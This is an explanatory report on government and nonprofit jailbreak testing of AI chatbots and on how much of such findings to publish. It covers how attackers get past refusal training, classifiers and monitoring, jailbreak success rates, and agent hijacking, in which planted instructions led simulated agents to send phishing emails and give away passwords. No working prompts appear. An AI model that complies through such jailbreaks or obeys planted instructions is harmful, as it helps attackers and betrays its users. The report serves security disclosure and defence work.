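# Publishing government jailbreak tests of AI chatbots: benefits, risks and how to disclose

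## What is a jailbreak, and what can a report about one reveal?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are the defences a developer builds against misuse, for example to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a chemical weapon or break into a company's network. Academics, hobbyists and criminals look for jailbreaks, and since 2023 governments have too. The main public bodies here, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models, often before release, and sometimes publish part of what they find. People disagree about how much they should publish, because the readers include both customers who rely on a safeguard and people who want to get round it.

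### How safeguards work, and how jailbreaks get past them

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, some of it about poisons, fraud and malware. Without further work, the model would answer questions on those subjects as readily as questions about cooking. Developers therefore add several layers of defence, and a jailbreak affects each one differently.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further on requests it should decline and rewards it for declining them. This gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. A jailbreak puts a forbidden request into a form that the training did not prepare the model to recognise, so the tendency to refuse is not triggered.

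The developer may place classifiers around the model. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. An attacker must then find a request that the main model understands well enough to answer, while the classifier fails to detect the harm in the request or the answer. A strict classifier also blocks legitimate questions, such as those from a chemistry student or a nurse asking about overdoses, so developers have reason to reserve the heaviest protection for a few subjects.

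Monitoring works mostly after the fact. The developer keeps records of conversations, runs automated checks over them and has staff review what the checks flag. Even a successful jailbreak leaves a record, but the record is useful only if someone recognises the jailbreak in it. When monitoring finds abuse, the developer can ban the account. This stops the person, at least until they open another account, but the jailbreak still works.

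The last two layers hinder people searching for a jailbreak more than people who already have one. Searching usually involves many failed attempts, any of which may draw attention, while someone who receives a finished method can skip that stage. Government testers who work by agreement with the developer presumably do not lose their account after a hundred suspicious requests, so their results may reflect the first two layers much better than the others.

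Open-weight models are a separate case because anyone can download their files and run them on their own machine, out of reach of the developer's monitoring and bans. Users can also alter the model to remove its refusal training. Davies (2025), a UK AISI researcher whose job is to attack models, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that safeguards had progressed much less for open-weight models than for models that stay on the developer's servers.

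### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in seriousness. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Davies compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information, and distinguished it from a one-off in which "the model said something toxic".

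The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because causing serious harm tends to take more than one answer. Someone trying to produce a pathogen would have dozens of questions, many of them about problems that came up along the way. A narrow jailbreak might get one of them answered, while a universal jailbreak would let the person keep asking, at least until the developer notices. The harm also depends on uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the model's help than with the tools they already have. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may provide very little uplift.

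Jailbreaking looks trivial on social media and difficult in company papers, partly because, as Davies explained, they concern different requests. On one model, the UK team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful content, because the developers had focused on the biological category. So a user can post an offensive answer an hour after launch even if the company accurately reports strong protection against bioweapons questions.

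Davies conceded that time is a rough measure. The talk also compared two models released six months apart. The UK team, which had broken every model it had tried, took about ten minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second. That is real progress, but the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes reflected public knowledge as well as the strength of the safeguards. Anyone reading "jailbroken in ten minutes" in a headline would want to know which requests the testers tried and whether they started from scratch.

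### The two government testers

Britain set up UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 in connection with the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. eWeek reported that its stated goal was to "explore all the risks". According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the responsible government department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and within a year the institute had more than 30 technical staff. The institute has since put that number above 100, with funding of £66 million a year.

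The name changed on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that "Security" better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The remit excluded bias and freedom of speech but still clearly covered jailbreaks, which are an obvious way for a would-be criminal to get help with such crimes from a commercial chatbot.

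The Biden administration announced the American body in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of an international effort to work out how governments should handle AI risks. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the institute's transformation into CAISI, described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MeriTalk reported that Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. CAISI continued to test models for security risks.

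The second change began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By early November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its published model evaluations from the preceding year carry the name CAISI, which is still more convenient.

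ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics influence or suppress the findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and prominence. The centre has, however, released draft guidance for measuring uplift, on which NIST is taking public comments until February 2027.

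### What access the testers get

Both bodies depend on the developers' consent. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that voluntary agreements give UK AISI access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said this covered almost every frontier model from a Western company. The American agreements began with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

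According to the same announcement, developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these models shows what they can do without their usual safeguards. To find out how hard the safeguards are to break, testers need a model with them switched on. A reader needs both kinds of test to judge a jailbreak, because it matters both whether someone can get past the safeguards and whether the model can do anything dangerous once they have.

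Companies' consent to testing can lapse. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days and that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share anything. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had called in July for a regulator with that power.

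The American review of new models is also voluntary. The framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised the details in August and had still not made them public in September.

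Because of this dependence, a tester that publishes embarrassing findings about a developer may find it harder to get access to the next model. But if it never publishes such findings, the public has little reason to assume there were none. Through their privileged access, government teams may also learn things about a safeguard that no outsider could work out, which makes what they publish more consequential.

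### How much a disclosure can contain

Suppose a government institute tests five chatbots, including Heron, made by the company Northmere (both names are invented). The testers ask each chatbot 50 forbidden questions about toxic chemicals. Using a single universal jailbreak, they get Heron to give usable answers to 46. The institute could report this at any of six levels of detail.

| Level of detail | What the institute's report would contain |
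|---|---|
| Bare statement | "We got past the safeguards of all five chatbots." |
| Success rates, models anonymised | "Model A answered 46 of 50 forbidden questions, Model B 41, Model C 30, Model D 12 and Model E 9." |
| Success rates, models named | "Heron, made by Northmere, answered 46 of 50", with the other four products named beside their scores. |
| General class of technique | The scores, and a sentence saying that the weakness lies in how Heron's safeguards handle long conversations. |
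| Working method | The exact prompts, their order and the settings, so that a reader could repeat the attack. |
| Harmful outputs | Heron's 46 answers, in full. |

The first three levels are headline results, which report that a model failed, how often it failed or how quickly, but not the method used. A bare statement that models failed is the least a tester can publish. UK AISI issued one in May 2024, when it announced that leading models were vulnerable to "even basic 'jailbreaks'". A hospital choosing a chatbot learns from such a statement that none of the tested models is safe from misuse, but not which one to buy.

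Anonymised rates also show how much the products differ. In the example they differ widely, and Model E shows that better safeguards are possible. But without names, all five companies can hint that Model E is theirs. Naming the models prevents this and gives the hospital the information it needs, but it also gives attackers a reason to start with Heron.

If a report names the class of technique, other engineers learn where to look for the same fault in their own products. How much an attacker learns depends on how broad the class is. "Long conversations" covers many possible attacks, but a narrower phrase might save a skilled person weeks. A sentence that looks harmless to its author can give the most away at this level of detail.

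With the working method, anyone who can copy text can jailbreak the chatbot until Northmere fixes the fault. A dangerous output stays dangerous after the fix, and readers can use it without the chatbot. But the method can sometimes be worse to release than the outputs. If the 50 questions had asked for rude limericks, the answers would be embarrassing, but the method would matter far more because it might also work on more harmful requests.

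Disclosures also don't have to follow the table's order. A typical social media post shows one harmful output but no success rate. A confidential letter to Northmere might contain the complete method while the public learns nothing.

### Who might receive it

The obvious recipient of a report is the developer, usually the only party that can repair the model. To do that, it needs the working method. From a result of "46 out of 50" alone, Northmere's engineers would learn that they have a problem but not where it is. UK AISI has worked this way with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its classifiers, where by Davies' account the team found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them. The developer of an open-weight model can do much less, because it cannot recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded.

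Other developers may have the same weakness without knowing it. They are also Northmere's competitors, and could use the news in a sales pitch.

Governments want to know what hostile states or criminals might do with a jailbroken model. But "the government" can include many people. Evaluators from several agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and an interagency task force gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which would be the natural place for the most dangerous outputs.

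Vetted researchers, meaning outsiders whose identity and purpose someone has checked, can repeat the test and say whether the institute got it right. Without them, everyone else has to trust the institute's figure of 46 and Northmere's account of the repair.

The public is the only audience that nobody can screen. It includes the hospital, journalists, legislators and Northmere's shareholders, as well as anyone who wants to know how to make a toxic chemical.

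### Why "should it be published?" has no single answer

Six levels of detail and five recipients make thirty combinations, and the right verdict differs among them. Few people would object to sending Northmere the working method. Most would think it reckless to post the same method for everyone on the day of discovery, while millions of people are using Heron, although some security researchers have long defended doing just that with software flaws. Two people who give opposite answers about whether to publish may not disagree at all, if one is thinking of the bare statement and the other of the prompts.

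Timing also changes the answer for each combination. A method that would be dangerous to publish now may be a useful teaching example a year later, provided that the fix has held and no other company's model has the same flaw. The severity of the finding matters too, and there are proposed scales for rating it. Recipients also talk to one another, and a method sent to five developers, two governments and a dozen researchers reaches hundreds of people. A tester who chooses a limited audience is therefore partly betting on how long it will stay limited.

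People disagree mostly about the disclosures in the middle of the table, from which the public would learn that Heron failed 46 times out of 50, and perhaps roughly why, but not how to reproduce the failures.

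## What have government testers published, and what did they hold back?

Since February 2024, government testers have mostly published results from the middle of that table. They have reported how often or how quickly they got past a model's safeguards, sometimes naming the model but rarely including anything a reader could copy. UK AISI did not name models at first, while CAISI, in its reports on Chinese products, has named both those products and the American ones it compared them with.

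### The first British findings

UK AISI published its first findings on 9 February 2024. Before the Bletchley summit, it had worked with Faculty AI, a British company, to test how hard it was to get round a language model's safeguards. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports the results in three sentences. Users broke the safeguards "immediately" with basic prompting and got help with a dual-use task (one with both legitimate and harmful applications). More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours and were within reach of fairly unskilled people. Some requests for harmful information needed no jailbreak, because the safeguards were not triggered.

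The institute did not name any model, identify the task, or give a success rate or number of attempts. It also left unclear how many large language models (LLMs) it had tested, since it wrote of "the LLM's safeguards" in one sentence and of LLMs in general in others. Some of the techniques involved fine-tuning (training the model further), which takes more skill than typing a prompt.

In the same post, UK AISI said that it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent "manipulation", and that it planned to publish only a selection of results, without proprietary, sensitive or national security information. AISI is probably worried more about manipulation by developers than by criminals. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to refuse those questions and little else, and so score well despite weak safeguards.

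A successful jailbreak may not have helped users much in 2023. UK AISI also found that language models and web search often gave users broadly the same information. The models were sometimes faster and could coach a user through a problem, but they were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off.

### Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow

The next publication, the UK AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (20 May 2024), described a proper experiment, run in April on five models from "major labs" that the public was already using. It called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The models are long out of date, so the results are now useful mainly as a record of how the institute tested and what it chose to publish. The safeguard results covered every model except Yellow, perhaps because the institute had limited some of its tests to the most capable models.

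The testers used two sets of forbidden questions. One came from HarmBench, a public collection. The other was private and asked for harmful information that people rarely need for legitimate purposes. The testers first asked each model the questions plainly, then tried again with an attack of their own, using one attack per model and only the standard programming interface. They developed each attack on a small set of questions and measured it on a different set, so that tailoring the attack to the test questions could not inflate the results. An AI grader, supplemented by human experts, judged whether the model had complied.

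When the testers asked without using a jailbreak, most of the models complied with relatively few requests, though Green complied with 28% of the private questions. When the testers used jailbreaks, all four models complied at least once in five tries on almost every question.

If an attack works on half of all attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five tries on about 97% of questions (1 − 0.5⁵). So an attack that succeeds on "almost every question" by this measure may still fail often. The measure is still a fair guide to what a patient attacker can get, provided that nobody at the company notices the failed attempts.

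UK AISI also checked whether the attacks made the models' answers less accurate, since a jailbroken model that gives a wrong recipe for something dangerous is less of a threat. The institute had no answer key it could report for the harmful questions, so it asked harmless questions on similar subjects and compared the models' answers with and without the attack. Accuracy did not fall substantially. The institute inferred that the models' harmful answers might also be correct, which is plausible, but it did not test this directly.

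The same exercise gave some idea of how much a jailbroken model could help an attacker. The models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. They solved simple hacking exercises meant for high-school students but struggled with those meant for university students, and none completed a long task on its own. An attacker in May 2024 could therefore have got much more help from these models by asking biology questions than by using them to hack.

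UK AISI withheld the models' names, its private questions and its prompts. It described its attacks in general terms and gave one simple example of the kind of trick that works. It sent each developer the detailed findings for that developer's model. It also said it was not assuring anyone that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

Some press coverage went further than what the institute had published. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* said the results concerned "four of the most used generative AI chatbots". UK AISI had said only that major labs had released the models and that the public used them, so readers could not check the claim. TechCentral.ie's *Popular LLMs are insecure, UK AI Safety Institute warns* (2024) described the safeguards of all five models as "ineffective". But the institute had shown safeguard results for only four,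 and even the worst of those refused most of the requests when testers asked plainly. It would have been accurate to call the models "vulnerable to basic attacks". Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) was more careful, and noted that outsiders did not know which models these were or whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

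Government testers sometimes named the models they tested. In November and December 2024 the British and American institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to the AI Security Institute's list of posts. But much of the testing stayed private. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described some of it, including tests in which government researchers found what CyberScoop called "previously undiscovered vulnerabilities" in the companies' models.

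In December 2025 UK AISI released its first public overview of two years of testing, covering more than 30 advanced models. It had previously shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says ministers wanted to "cut through hype and misinformation".

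The main finding on safeguards in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The report said these jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy "close to" that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This was a stronger claim than the institute could make in May 2024, when it had to infer the accuracy of such answers from harmless questions. But the report gave no success rates for individual systems, and readers cannot verify the "close to" comparison.

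UK AISI measured progress by how long an expert needed to jailbreak a model. In tests of biological misuse, this took ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Only a newly developed universal jailbreak worked on the second model. UK AISI expected a novice to take far longer. It also cautioned that a high rate of compliance may not indicate risk, since the answers might be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

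Ministers described the result more positively. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that "huge strides" were being made and that the time needed for a jailbreak had risen "between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The arithmetic is right, but it compares only two models. UK AISI had not said that they came from the same developer, so they may not be successive generations. The government's claim also left out the restriction to biological misuse. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) repeated the 40-fold figure, though its headline also said that safeguards were still vulnerable.

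UK AISI also published evidence of weaker safeguards. Some very recent models could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. Even within a single category of misuse, protection was uneven, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

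UK AISI also examined whether more capable models resist attack better. It held a public contest with Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security, in which people attacked a range of models. It then compared each model's resistance with its score on a test of difficult science questions. The scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Safeguards seem to get stronger when a developer spends money and effort on them, not just because a model becomes more capable.

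If protection depends on the developer's effort, customers would want to know which developers make that effort. UK AISI did not say, writing that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". But it did credit some of the progress to defences such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a form of safety training, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. An informed reader could therefore guess which developers had made the better-protected models, but could not confirm it. UK AISI also withheld its attacks and the details of its most dangerous test tasks.

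UK AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions. By late October 2026, its list of posts contained no second edition, and the newer results came out one model at a time.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

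CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks, such as answering email, and a hijacker plants instructions in the material it reads. Unlike jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker, hijacking makes the user the victim. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

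Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the jailbreak prompts were public. CAISI therefore had no secret method to protect. Ticong gave compliance rates of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models, a similar gap. Ticong also reported that CAISI ran the model files itself instead of using the developer's service, so the DeepSeek results don't reflect any filters the company adds for its own customers.

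The announcement of the 94% figure was also political. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used it to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's findings also covered price, performance and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) listed price, hijacking and politics among the main points. None of this makes the number wrong, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether the department would have publicized the opposite result as eagerly.

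CAISI's next reports on Chinese models gave no safeguard results, so their lack of bad news about jailbreaks doesn't show that the models resisted them. In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that covered capability and censorship. In May 2026, it published figures on the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Both reports named the American models used for comparison.

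CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covered safeguards again and this time described the test in some detail. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from a Beijing company, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable such model when it was released. CAISI gave the model 30 malicious hacking requests, each with a clearly stated harmful or unauthorised purpose. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model it compared. The testers measured how often the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, because a model can comply without giving useful information.

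GLM-5.2 did well on this test, refusing most of the requests even under the best jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed. It did worse on practical work. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, with no openly malicious framing, and it never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, though CAISI did not check the answers for accuracy.

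In a short announcement, CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" and said the model appeared potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. So CAISI has at least been willing to publish a partly favourable result about a Chinese product. Z.ai had reported no safeguard tests of its own for the model.

The comparison with American models is uneven because CAISI tested the closed American models with the safeguards that public users encounter, including classifiers, but ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers without added protection. Someone who downloads the model files would run them this way, but a customer of Z.ai's service might get different results. Since anyone with the files can also remove the refusal training, CAISI treated its results as a minimum estimate of how easily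 people could misuse GLM-5.2.

The two governments' testers then assessed Kimi K3 together, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later, four days before the company's own deadline for letting anyone download the model. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent" it from attempting offensive hacking during their tests, but they gave no refusal rate and mentioned no jailbreak.

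The testers gave more detail about what Kimi K3 could do. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 with some safeguards switched off for the test. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, on a network without active defenders. The testers named both Chinese models but did not name the individual American ones.

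### American models by name

In February 2026, UK AISI also published an attack method in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, after sharing the results with Anthropic and OpenAI. It withheld the attack strings, the code and some algorithmic details.

That spring UK AISI published a jailbreak result that named an American product, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's description of the model's tests and risks at launch, said the model was released in April with "our strongest set of safeguards to date". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests. It worked on every such request in the test, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

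The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI's strongest safeguards may still take an expert only six hours to break. Six hours is also long compared with the ten minutes sometimes needed for less protected subjects. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* added that OpenAI had supplied the malicious requests. The test therefore measured whether the safeguards blocked the requests OpenAI wanted blocked, and would not have revealed harmful requests it had overlooked.

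The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but that UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The public learned that the jailbreak existed, how long it took and what it covered, but not whether the updates fixed it.

A developer may also publish a government's findings. Penligent, a security company, summarised OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5.6. According to that summary, UK AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to make the model any worse at hacking. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A developer that publishes such findings controls the wording and timing, though OpenAI evidently included some unflattering ones here.

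By 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was also naming models in its posts about other risks. Some posts named the model in the title, including evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities and of GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned behaviour in simulations.

### Who gets named

Whether testers need a developer's permission to test a model partly explains what they publish. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website without needing permission, so Z.ai could not withdraw access if it disliked the result. UK AISI tests closed models by agreement with the companies, and it withheld their names in its two broadest publications on safeguards. GPT-5.5 is an important exception, because UK AISI published a failure by a company whose cooperation it needs.

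National interest is probably also part of the explanation. In CAISI's safeguard results for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, the American models serve mainly as a safer comparison. That may fairly reflect how they performed, but CAISI chose Chinese products as the subject each time, on instructions from the White House. The results are of little use for judging which American model is easiest to jailbreak.

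Naming a model may put pressure on its developer, but it also lets outsiders check the result. Anyone with suitable computers could download R1-0528 and try public jailbreaks on it. Outsiders couldn't do this for Green because only the institute and the companies concerned knew which model it was. However, UK AISI's anonymised reports covered American-style closed systems, which CAISI's series on Chinese models covered little, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a broader view of why protection varies.

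The table gives the level of detail that each publication reached on safeguards.

| Publication | Models | Detail about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, February 2024 | Unnamed | Bare statement, with rough times |
| UK AISI, May 2024 | Anonymised by colour | Success rates and a general description of the attacks |
| CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025 | Chinese and American models named | Success rates |
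| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Chinese and American models named | None |
| UK AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | Anonymised | Bare statement for all systems, and expert time for some |
| UK AISI on an attack method, February 2026 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences named | Part of the working method |
| The Decoder on UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Named | Expert time and the range of requests unblocked |
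| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Chinese and American models named | None |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Chinese and American models named | Success rates, amount of detail in answers and test design |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Chinese models named, American ones grouped in the text | Bare statement |
| Penligent on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, 2026 | Named | Bare statement, with rough times |

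## What good can publishing the results do?

Supporters hope that publishing results will push developers to spend more on safeguards and help customers choose between products. They also say it exposes exaggerated safety claims, informs lawmakers, gives researchers a benchmark for progress and lets outsiders check the testers' work. Several of these effects depend on results that name the models and compare them fairly, which government testers have seldom published for American products. A nonprofit has produced the fullest such comparison.

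### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. The leaderboard ranks models by how cheaply an attacker could find a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind the first edition, which covered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI.

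The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. It assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The team used the attacks to make harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. To save money, it first tried every attack on eight requests per field and tested only the more successful ones further. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a field. To work, it had to produce specific, usable instructions, so it failed if the model agreed to help but then gave a safety lecture.

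| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok, and one in 56 on Gemini. When the expert chose the combinations, more than three quarters worked on Grok and almost half on Gemini. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because 1,000 tries can all fail even when some combinations work. If one combination in a thousand worked, a random sample of that size would miss all of them more than a third of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

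The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more but can work much better against strong safeguards. UK AISI, which uses such attacks, broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing before launch, so a skilled and patient attacker may still be able to break a model that tops FAR.AI's ranking.

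The launch post also describes the test conditions as identical, which is nearly right. The team first screened the newest Claude and GPT models at a medium reasoning setting, and ran Gemini and Grok at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference favoured Gemini and Grok, the two that did badly. A bigger weakness was that the automated graders missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in a set of 600 answers that humans also judged. They wrongly flagged only about 2% of the failed attempts, so the true totals may be higher. The team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, or how much they would help someone cause harm.

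Along with the results, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under it, no attack that someone could readily find or assemble from a set of common techniques should reliably get a model's help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Several developers already meet this standard with defences such as filters on requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning. A developer that falls short therefore can't easily claim that the problem is unsolvable.

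FAR.AI withheld details of successful attacks that might help someone repeat them. It sent the companies an uncensored report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It also gave the affected companies full transcripts. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the uncensored report. The public version still discusses general types of attack technique and includes two shortened exchanges.

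Anthropic said the findings reflected sustained investment in its safeguards. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the findings were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because jailbreaks differ in severity. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment. Shah's objection is reasonable because FAR.AI counted jailbreaks without measuring how much harm each could do. But every request concerned weapons or hacking, and differences in severity can hardly explain a gap between 249 jailbreaks and none.

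### Does publicity make developers spend more on safeguards?

Safeguards at some developers improved greatly between 2024 and 2026. In May 2024, UK AISI's simple attacks worked on almost every question for all four models it tested. Two years later, two flagship models withstood 1,500 attacks. Publishing test results may have helped, but other changes in those years could also explain the improvement. Models became more capable, so developers had more to fear from misuse. Government teams reported flaws privately, California and New York passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish safety reports, and the companies gained customers whom a scandal might drive away.

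The timing suggests that published comparisons of named chatbots did not play a large role in improving safeguards. Timm and colleagues trace the strongest safeguards to layered defences that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models appeared that September, and FAR.AI's leaderboard came ten months later, so neither can have prompted those defences. Earlier publicity might have, since academics and hobbyists had long been posting jailbreaks of named chatbots. But UK AISI was also testing both companies' defences and helping to fix them, which could explain the improvement just as well.

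Some companies protected biology and neglected other subjects. Gemini and Grok resisted biological requests much better than chemical or explosives ones. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave said that voluntary commitments had concentrated on biology first and that safeguards take about a year to mature. Dangerous questions are also easier to identify in biology. Grok 4.5 eliminated all ten universal biology jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but was no better in the other four fields. SpaceXAI would probably have spread its effort more widely if embarrassment over jailbreaks in general had driven the work.

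FAR.AI says in a newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, that its testing of GPT-5 and its disclosure of a benchmark on persuasion led to fixes by OpenAI and Google. This is some direct testimony in favour of publicity, but FAR.AI has an interest in claiming influence, and the newsletter does not separate what the group told the companies from what it told the public.

According to Gleave, one developer treated a report of a serious universal jailbreak as its top priority, while another answered a similar report with "that's not on our roadmap". Private reports evidently don't get every company to act, and publicity would make the most difference at the second one.

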